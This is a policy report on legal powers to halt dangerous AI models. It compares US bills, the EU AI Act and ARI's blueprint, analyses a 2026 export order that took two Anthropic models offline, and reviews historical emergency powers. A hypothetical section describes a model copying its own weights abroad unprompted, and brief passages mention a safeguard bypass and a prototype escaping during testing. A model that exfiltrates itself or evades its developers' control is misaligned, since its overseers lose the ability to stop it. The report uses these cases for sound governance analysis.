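ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the Kill Switch Act a "commonsense safeguard" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), even though the bill lacks the short deadline in ARI's own blueprint.

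Whether a company can afford to ignore an order depends on the size of the fine. The Kill Switch Act allows fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. The smallest company it covers earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year could pay each day's fine with about three and a half hours' revenue. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is $10 million per violation per day, but the Act also makes wilful violations a crime, which executives of a rich company may fear more. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

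### A model copies itself and nobody is harmed

Suppose a large American developer discovers that one of its models has copied its own weights to rented machines in Brazil. The developer released the model two months ago in the United States and Europe. The model was doing ordinary work for a customer when it copied itself, and nobody had told it to. Nobody has been harmed, and investigators do not know what the copy is doing.

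The developer can switch off its own copies and call the Brazilian cloud company, which can shut down the rented machines. Neither needs an emergency law to do this, but the law matters if one of them refuses, hesitates or keeps quiet.

Under current American law, no federal official has a power designed for an AI model's escape from its developer's control. California's reporting law might not apply either, because, as enacted in 2025, it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The developer would still have to report an escape that harmed no one if the model had deceived it in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It would then have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there was an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

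In Europe, developers that signed the code of practice for general-purpose models have promised to report within five days if a model copies its weights out of their systems. The Commission could then examine the model and demand that the provider reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It normally has to give a company at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, but it can skip this step if the matter is urgent. If the escape were harmless, the Commission would still have to conclude that it was urgent, and might later have to defend that conclusion in court.

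| Text | Could anyone act before harm occurs? | Who | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the escape poses a systemic risk | European Commission | Normally after ten working days or more, sooner if urgent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, the escape itself is enough | Secretary of Homeland Security | Once the Secretary has consulted and decided |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Yes, with a material risk of mass harm | Secretary of Commerce | At once, if there is no time for notice |
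| SAFE AI Act | Yes, through an emergency halt | Secretary of Commerce | Almost as soon as the law is in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Only if mass harm is an imminent threat | Federal judge | When the judge rules |
| ARI's blueprint | Yes, if severe harm is imminent | Senior official | At once, with 72 hours to go to court |
| California's recommendations | Yes, if the state treats it as an emergency | State authorities | Depends on the future law |

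The MONITOR Act's main safeguard is the licence, which the regulator would have granted this model two months ago. Licensing would help only if the tests had revealed that the model might escape, or if the regulator used its power to block a dangerous model after release.

The Kill Switch Act fits the case best, because a model that gains access to its own weights without permission meets the definition of lost control. But the company has 15 days to report an incident, so Homeland Security might not learn of the escape until two weeks after it happened. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second, so the copy in Brazil could have copied itself to several other countries before noon on Monday.

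The bill might also not apply if the model escaped during a security test before its release, as OpenAI's prototype did in July. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill covers only technology that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. A government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the model left the controlled environment, but the bill would still not apply if the company had not offered the model to others. The FRONTIER Act would apply because it covers internal use.

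Both bills also direct their orders at the company that develops or offers the model, but that company no longer controls the copy in Brazil. To stop that copy, an order has to bind whoever runs the machines. A pooled-compute agency with power over the data centre could give such an order directly, but only if the Brazilian machines were part of the pool.

### Detection, alarm, response and drills

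In *Taking control* (2023), Andrea Miotti, who also co-wrote the proposal for the MAGIC consortium, and Akash Wasil propose that the consortium be able to halt training or use of a model outside its own facility as well. Their proposed emergency system for doing this has four parts: detection, alarm, response and drills.

Detection comes first because a legal deadline starts only when someone notices a problem. In the invented case, the developer could have noticed an unusually large transfer out of its network, and the cloud company a new customer loading a very large model. Neither sign proves an escape, but a monitoring centre that received both within minutes could connect them much sooner than two companies that reported to different governments.

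Whoever raises the alarm has to know in advance whom to call and which signs justify waking a minister. If every suspicious transfer set off the highest alarm, officials would soon stop answering. A graded system makes that less likely, because a first sign brings in only investigators, while a confirmed escape goes straight to the decision-maker.

The response to an emergency is a halt. Miotti and Wasil call for a kill switch. For a model running on many machines, this means rehearsed instructions to many operators. Drills test whether the instructions work. If five operators each had an independent 95 per cent chance of carrying out an order on time, all five would do so in only 77 per cent of cases. If practice raised each operator's chance to 99 per cent, all five would do so in 95 per cent of cases.

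A drill can also test the law. Officials could run the Brazilian case against a clock to find out who believes they have the authority to act. The drill could reveal, before a real escape, that two departments each claim the decision, or that neither can give orders to the cloud company. However, a kill switch for a whole country's AI models is itself a tempting target for attackers, and every drill teaches more people how it works.

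Miotti and Wasil's plan depends on the consortium, which does not exist, and on a worldwide limit on training runs. In 2026, Chatham House, an international affairs research institute in London, proposed a plan that requires less. Governments would draft agreements before a crisis and give AI safety institutes set roles in the response.

The response to the Chernobyl accident supports preparing texts early. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Sweden had detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September governments had adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. They moved quickly partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Before the accident, governments had shown little interest in making those guidelines binding.

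Those conventions also show how limited such an agreement may be. They require a state to warn others about an accident whose radiation could cross its borders, and they allow it to ask for help, but they give nobody the power to order another country to shut down a reactor. An AI agreement prepared in advance could require a government to report an escaped model within hours and let foreign investigators see the network records. In the Brazilian case, this would speed up the search considerably, but Brazil would still decide whether to switch the machines off.

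AI safety institutes are a sensible choice for the technical work. The British and American ones already test frontier models, and they could help to establish whether two suspicious events involved the same model. The institutes could also agree on a severity scale, so that an "escape" meant the same thing in every country. But neither the British nor the American institute can order a company to stop a model, so their warnings matter only if someone with legal power is ready to receive them. The SAFE draft would partly fix this in the United States by giving the American institute, CAISI, regulatory powers.

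Waiting for a crisis to make an agreement acceptable is also risky. Chernobyl's radiation was measurable in Sweden within two days, but a model that copied itself quietly might leave no public evidence for months. Governments that disagreed about whether anything had happened would not sign an agreement, however well prepared it was.

### Who could declare an emergency across borders today

The European Commission comes closest, since it can restrict a model in all 27 EU member states with one decision. Its power covers only the European market, so it could make the American developer withdraw the model from European customers but could not send an order to a data centre in Brazil.

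The UN Security Council could in theory determine that an AI model threatens international peace and then require all UN members to act. It has applied the term to more than wars. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. A binding decision on an AI model would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, a group that includes the United States and China. The Council has discussed AI but has no procedure for an AI emergency, no technical staff to confirm one and no list of operators to call.

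The institution that Stubb and Støre proposed could produce a shared warning within days if governments had agreed on capability thresholds beforehand. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General could act at once, but no government has adopted the draft.

For now, a cross-border emergency would start with phone calls. In the Brazilian case, the developer would probably call the cloud company first and then the US government, which would ask the Brazilian government for help. Brazilian police or courts could act under ordinary criminal law if they suspected a crime, such as paying for the machines with stolen money. If the model had rented the machines with funds it was allowed to spend, a prosecutor might struggle to identify an offence.

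US orders would have the widest effect in practice, because most leading developers are American and have to obey them wherever their customers live. A foreign government that considered an American model dangerous could block it at home and ask the US government to restrict it elsewhere.

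## The US order that took two AI models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an order that made Anthropic's two most capable AI models unavailable to customers everywhere within hours. The department had no law written for this purpose and used export controls, which normally govern what companies may sell abroad. It withdrew the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on whether the order was legal.

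### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

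Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on Thursday. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reconstructs what followed, mainly from officials who spoke anonymously. Senior officials met on Friday morning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with about half a dozen of them, who urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. He argued that the bypass was narrow and less dangerous than one that defeated all the safeguards. A White House official said that the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof".

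At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", meaning anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The rule applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's legal complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models and kept its other models online.

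### Negotiation and return

Over the next two weeks Anthropic's staff negotiated with officials. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". These were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access the next day.

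| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Available to the public | Available to selected security partners |
| 12–26 June | Offline for all customers | Offline for all customers |
| 26–30 June | Offline for all customers | Available to approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | Available to the public | Available to approved US organisations, with talks about other partners |

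Anthropic made several promises in return. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the company would look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases, including those of future models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists early government access to the company's most capable models, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government research. The company had trained a new filter that stopped the reported bypass more than 99 per cent of the time, but it blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

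### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the act, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, and Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

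Lutnick relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, a power the department had apparently never used. The other covers goods and technology that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order applied to all foreign nationals, so a Canadian hospital needed a licence just as a Russian spy agency did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this scope as odd for an order based on a short list of countries.

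The main dispute is about the word "export". A customer of a hosted model sends it text and receives text back, while the weights stay on the company's servers. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But a Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the department itself explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

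The department's earlier opinions also count against the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

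The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory with access to a model might copy its abilities through distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to the model and training another model on the answers. If a laboratory can do this, giving it access comes close to giving it the technology. The Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. Engineers can sometimes do this with great effort, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that the mere possibility of distillation should not count for more.

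Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers the government another argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He explains that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A model's answer could meet this definition if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. He considers the legal authority plausible on its face but doubts that it extends to a ban on all foreign access. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and identified no dangerous answers or controlled items.

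Export law fits the weights best, since they are the technology itself. But an order covering only the weights would have let customers keep using the models, and it might have barred some of the foreign researchers needed to repair the safeguards. The order that the department had the strongest legal basis to issue would therefore have done little about the danger. A law that expressly covers running a model, as several bills introduced since do, would avoid the question of what counts as an export.

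### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers work in Canada and had lost access to Fable 5. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to cancel the order, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It argued that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared the order would set a precedent. "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company," he asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

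Anthropic was not a party to the case. While negotiating with the administration, it publicly thanked officials for their work on a solution. Legion dropped its claims after officials withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The department therefore never had to defend its reading of the law before a judge.

Other short emergency orders could escape review in the same way. Legion took 11 days to file its case, and the order ended seven days later. ARI's blueprint would require the government to go to court within 72 hours, so a judge would see the evidence even if no customer could afford to sue.

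### The order as an emergency measure

The government issued a binding letter about a day after Jassy's warning, and Anthropic complied within hours. The shutdown worked because Anthropic had not published the models' weights. It is unclear what the speed achieved, because the public had already used Fable 5 for three days and nobody has reported an attack that the shutdown prevented.

Officials disclosed very little evidence. Lutnick's letter cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence but gave no facts to support it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that other companies' public models had the same capability. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in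 an open letter on 14 June. The government has not published a technical assessment that would let outsiders judge whether it or Anthropic is right.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing information on 18 June. Their request, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contained twelve questions, including who had tested the model, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem. It also asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires before it controls an emerging technology. The four members included Lieu and Obernolte, who had not yet introduced their own bills.

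The order was also much broader than the reported problem. It took offline a product with hundreds of millions of users because of a fault in one set of safeguards. It also covered Mythos 5, a less restricted model for selected partners, although a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards does not by itself make Mythos 5 more dangerous. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model, as the company already did with requests its filters blocked. But officials who no longer trusted those filters might reasonably have doubted that the filters would catch every cybersecurity request.

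The length of the shutdown matters as much as its breadth. If each day offline costs $100 million and a real emergency would cause $10 billion in damage, as assumed earlier, an 18-day shutdown is worthwhile only if it has more than an 18 per cent chance of preventing that damage. On these figures, a stop of a day or two while experts checked Amazon's findings would have been much easier to justify.

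Foreign users had the least protection. They lost access without warning, their governments had no formal part in the decision, and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. CEPA, a research institute in Washington, writes that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls encourage buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones. The damage to Europeans was the same whatever the motive, but Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, does not regard the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), he allows that it may have reflected a legitimate security concern.

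Anthropic could reply only by telephone on the day of the order, and customers had no chance to comment. The company and the government disagree about how the calls went. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The department also gave no test that Anthropic had to pass to end the order, which applied "until further notice". The company got its models back online by negotiating, and its promises went well beyond the reported fault. Many of them extended work it already did with the government, and it may have made them willingly, but an official who can keep a product offline indefinitely can ask for almost anything in return for restoring it.

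### Precaution, improvised licensing or pressure

The administration presented the order as a precaution. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious bypass and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended the order in Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said no such review was needed. The precaution may have been justified, but only people with access to the government's evaluation can judge that.

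Others see an improvised licensing system. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that only ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and said it was not imposing compulsory licensing. By late June officials were approving the list of organisations that could use Mythos 5. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

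A third explanation is that the administration was putting pressure on a company it already disliked. Anthropic was still in court over the Pentagon's decision to declare it a supply chain risk. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon's measures had been illegal punishment for criticism (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a separate case the following month (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*), but neither ruling was about the export order.

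Some facts count against retaliation as the main cause. The warning came from one of Anthropic's own investors, officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and they lifted the order in less than three weeks. They also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, although only Anthropic received an order with penalties. The licensing explanation has the most support because it depends on what officials did, not on their motives. It is also compatible with either of the others, since officials can use an improvised licence as a sincere precaution or as a punishment.

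Kessler's later statements strengthen that reading. Swift (2026), *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that he described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that declines the voluntary review, which can begin up to 30 days before release, now has reason to expect a letter like Lutnick's.

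### Rasser's review agency

Martijn Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) proposes a permanent replacement for such letters. Rasser argues that the government had no trusted way to check Amazon's claim and no remedy in proportion to it. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with enough money and staff, and to give the government new legal powers for emergencies. The same procedure would apply to every developer whose model raised comparable security questions. Over time, the United States and its allies would recognise each other's reviews.

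One objection is that AI companies or politicians would capture the agency. Rasser replies that the present system is already open to capture, because one company's private, unchecked claims can determine what happens to another company's product. He wants specific safeguards against capture. He does not assume that Anthropic was right about the bypass, and his argument does not depend on whether the June order was retaliation, since even sound evidence needs a proper procedure.

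Such an agency could have tested Amazon's findings and Anthropic's reply by the same method, then chosen a milder measure than a worldwide shutdown. Recognising allies' reviews would spare developers repeated tests, but that alone would not give allies a say when the US government stopped a model. Congress would also have to address the powers the Commerce Department already claims. If the department kept them, a secretary who found the new agency too slow could bypass it with another letter. The exclusive procedure in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would prevent this for imminent catastrophic risks.

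## How emergency powers are limited and how well the limits have held

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied "until further notice", and the order ended before any judge could review it. Open-ended orders and a lack of court review were problems with emergency powers long before AI. Governments and international bodies have used these powers in wars, oil crises and epidemics, and lawmakers have tried several ways to keep them short and lawful. Some of those limits held, but others failed, often for reasons that would also apply to an AI agency.

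### Six checks and how each can fail

When a crisis threatened the Roman Republic, the Senate could ask the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. He took command for at most six months and was supposed to restore the old order. Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The law of the exception*, treat this office as the model for one type of emergency power. The dictator did not decide whether there was an emergency. Some later constitutions let the same person declare the emergency and exercise the powers. Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president do both after consulting the prime minister, the heads of both chambers of parliament and the Constitutional Council.

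In what Ferejohn and Pasquino call the legislative model, parliament instead passes an ordinary law that gives the government extra powers. Established democracies have mostly done this since the Second World War and left the emergency clauses in their constitutions unused. Parliament keeps more control this way, and courts can review the law like any other. But an ordinary law may stay in force until parliament repeals it, so the extra powers can outlast the crisis. The American AI bills follow this model.

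Lawmakers can add the same checks to either type:

| Check | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One body declares the emergency, another acts | Officials giving themselves power | Both bodies answer to the same leader |
| Vote threshold | One member or a small faction acting alone | Members all rely on the same information |
| Sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it | Powers that last because nobody ends them | Renewal becomes routine |
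| Published reasons | Orders without a factual basis | Officials classify the evidence |
| Court review | Orders that exceed the law or treat someone unfairly | Judges defer to officials, or the order ends first |
| Compensation | Officials ignoring the costs they impose on others | Fear of the bill delays a necessary order |

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed that emergency powers in the United States should expire unless Congress renewed them by increasingly large majorities. The president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress had met and voted. A simple majority could extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would need 60 per cent of the votes, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later period 80 per cent. The government would therefore need more and more votes from outside its own party to keep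 the emergency going. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and the state to compensate innocent people it had detained.

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) doubted that a country could neatly separate emergencies from its normal constitution. They feared that a ready-made emergency regime would make it easier to suspend rights.

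South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the rising threshold. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60 per cent. But in March 2020 the government responded to Covid-19 by declaring a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law that let a minister renew it month by month. It lasted just over two years, and the 60 per cent rule never applied. Strict limits on an emergency power therefore achieve little if officials can use a less restricted power for the same purpose.

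### Why five votes may be worth no more than one

A vote threshold can reduce false alarms without missing many real emergencies. Suppose that an agency has five members. Each approves a real emergency with a probability of 0.9 and a false one with a probability of 0.1, and each reaches a view independently. The chance that at least three approve a real emergency is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five do:

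10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

The same calculation with 0.1 and 0.9 exchanged gives the chance that they approve a false one.

| Votes needed | Real emergency approved | False emergency approved |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.999% | 41% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| Five of five | 59% | 0.001% |

Requiring three of five members to agree is much better than relying on any single member, who would miss one real emergency in ten and approve one false alarm in ten. Requiring all five to agree would almost eliminate false alarms, but the agency would fail to act in 41 per cent of real emergencies.

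These results depend on the members judging independently. If all five follow the recommendation of the same report, and that report is right nine times out of ten, every vote will be unanimous. The agency will then approve 90 per cent of real emergencies and 10 per cent of false ones, whatever the threshold. With a three-vote rule, that is nearly 12 times as many false alarms as in the table. A unanimous vote would contain no more information than the report itself.

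The difference matters most when real emergencies are rare. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 alarms are real. Five independent members with a three-vote rule would approve about ten real emergencies and eight false ones. If all five followed the same report, they would approve nine real emergencies and 99 false ones. The agency could reduce false approvals by commissioning two independent reports of the same quality and acting only when both confirmed the emergency. It would then approve just 1 per cent of false alarms but miss 19 per cent of real emergencies.

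### The shared oil reserve

The International Energy Agency (IEA) runs the closest existing equivalent to a shared reserve with an agreed trigger. Industrial countries founded it in 1974, after the previous year's oil crisis. According to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*, every member except net exporters must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports.

AGSI, a research institute in Washington, points out that the agency itself owns no oil. Members keep their own stocks and choose who holds them. The government holds them in the United States, a separate agency holds them in Germany, and oil companies are legally required to hold them in the United Kingdom.

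Under the founding treaty of the International Energy Agency (IEA), the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, if the members as a group lose at least 7 per cent of their normal oil supply, or can reasonably expect to, each must cut its consumption by 7 per cent and share the available oil. At a loss of 12 per cent, the required cut rises to 10 per cent. The IEA's secretariat determines whether the shortfall exists. A committee of members then checks the data, and the Governing Board, on which every member sits, reviews the finding. These steps can take up to eight days, and members then have 15 more days to act.

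The measures start unless the board votes to stop or change them, so a divided board cannot block them. Each country has three basic votes, and another 100 votes are divided among the countries according to oil consumption. Under the original 1974 text, the United States had 51 of the 148 votes. Stopping the measures took 60 per cent of all votes and at least 36 of the 48 basic votes, which meant at least 12 of the 16 countries had to agree. The United States therefore could not stop the measures alone, but any five countries could keep them in place.

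Members have never used the 7 per cent rule for a stock release. They have preferred a looser procedure, in which the secretariat estimates the loss, consults the industry and recommends a release, and governments agree on it. The IEA expects this to take a couple of days. Members have released stocks together six times:

| Date | Cause | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, partly from lower consumption |
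| September 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million barrels |
| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
| April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 120 million barrels |
| March 2026 | War in the Middle East | 400 million barrels agreed, 426 million pledged |

The 2026 release is the hardest test so far. The war began on 28 February and cut exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier level. IEA (2026) reports that all 32 members agreed to the release on 11 March, a day after an emergency meeting. The United States pledged 172 million barrels, or 40 per cent of the total, according to the IEA's list. Canada and Mexico, which have no duty to hold stocks, promised extra production.

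Delivery took much longer than the decision. Each government has to release its own oil under its own law. In New Zealand, for example, an act of Parliament leaves it to the governor-general to proclaim a petroleum emergency. By mid-October members had released about 330 million barrels, and Spain had delivered 3.7 million of the 11.5 million it had promised, according to The Business Times' *IEA to speed up release of oil stocks* (2026). Germany was still working on approval of its releases in October, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026). A month later the total was 349 million, and the IEA expected deliveries to continue until the end of February 2027, according to *وكالة الطاقة الدولية* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

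The IEA could urge members to release their oil faster but could not take it from them. The strongest pressure came from the US government, which threatened to stop diesel exports to Europe unless governments there did more to curb prices (Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten*). The IEA describes its system as a response to lost supply, not a tool for controlling prices. The supply loss in 2026 was real, but President Trump also wanted cheaper fuel before the November elections and was pressing for it. An agreed purpose can change in this way as an emergency continues, even if the original decision was sound.

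### The World Health Organization in 2003 and 2009

The World Health Organization (WHO) had almost no emergency authority when SARS, a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, spread from China in early 2003. Under rules dating from 1969, it could publish information about an outbreak only with the approval of the country concerned. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) describes how the WHO acted anyway. In April it advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, without involving the authorities there. It later extended the warnings to ten areas, including parts of Canada, and publicly criticised China for withholding information.

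SARS infected 8,096 people and killed 774, but human-to-human transmission ended within months. Most governments considered the WHO's intervention a success, and in 2005 they wrote much of what it had done into new International Health Regulations. The WHO's director-general can now declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts, even if the affected country objects. The director-general can then recommend measures but cannot order them, and the recommendations expire after three months unless renewed.

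The next large test, swine flu in 2009, went worse. The WHO declared it an emergency in April and a pandemic in June. The pandemic declaration triggered contracts that required several governments to buy vaccine. The virus proved milder than they had feared, and many doses went unused. Critics discovered that some of the WHO's advisers on pandemics had worked for vaccine makers. The WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to protect them from outside pressure. In 2011, a review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy.

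The WHO now publishes the names of committee members. In 2013 it also separated its global pandemic phases from the measures it advises each country to take, so a WHO declaration is no longer a signal for every government to act at the same time.

Covid-19 exposed the risk of declaring an emergency too late. The WHO's expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general did not declare an emergency until 30 January. Governments later amended the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. They did not give the WHO power to impose measures on any country.

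### The Security Council's terrorist lists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council used two new kinds of emergency power. One came within three weeks, when the Council passed Resolution 1373, which required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism and tighten border controls. Until then the Council had mostly dealt with particular conflicts. Kreuder-Sonnen argues that it was now legislating for the world, without the consent that countries normally give to a treaty. It legislated this way again in 2004, 2014 and 2017, with less opposition over time.

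The Council also greatly expanded a list of people and organisations that it linked to al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Every country had to freeze their assets and refuse them entry. A committee of the Council's 15 members managed the list by consensus, so any one member could block a name's removal. Listed people could not see the evidence against them or appeal to a court.

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was added to the UN Security Council's sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. He sued, and in September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the measure against him because nobody had told him the reasons for it or given him a chance to answer them. The court could stop EU institutions from applying the list in a way that violated EU law, though it could not overrule the Security Council. The EU then sent him a summary of reasons and kept his assets frozen,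 so he had to sue again.

In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official, to examine requests for removal from the UN list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee. In 2011 the Council strengthened the post by reversing the voting rule. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, after 11 years.

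In July 2013 the Court of Justice gave its final judgment in his case and explained how judges should handle secret evidence. At least one of the stated reasons for listing a person must have adequate factual support. Judges may examine confidential material without showing it to the listed person, who should normally receive a summary. If officials refuse to show the evidence even to the court, the judges decide without it.

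These reforms were real but incomplete. The Ombudsperson serves only people on the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, not those under other UN sanctions. A recommendation usually takes several months, and the person's assets stay frozen during that time.

### When emergency powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen's 2019 article emphasises that emergency powers tend to become permanent. An international body rarely uses such powers against the wishes of its strongest members, and those members can later block attempts to remove the powers. Officials also know more than their critics about whether the danger has passed.

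That explains why the Security Council kept its legislative power, but not why it gave listed people more protection, since the United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers unchanged. Kreuder-Sonnen offers a fuller explanation in *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, published by E-International Relations and based on his book from the same year. He argues that the outcome depends on which side can make the more convincing case about proportionality. Supporters of a power have the stronger case if people still feel the threat and the measures seem to have worked, while opponents have it if the threat has faded or the measures violate widely recognised individual rights.

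| Emergency power | Conditions when governments argued over it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council laws for all countries | Fear of terrorism still high in 2004; burden fell on states | Kept and used again |
| Security Council terrorist list | Fear lower by 2006–2012; individuals had no hearing | Cut back |
| WHO measures against SARS | Apparent success; burden fell on a few states | Written into the 2005 rules |
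| WHO measures against swine flu | Disease milder than feared; vaccine unused | Cut back |
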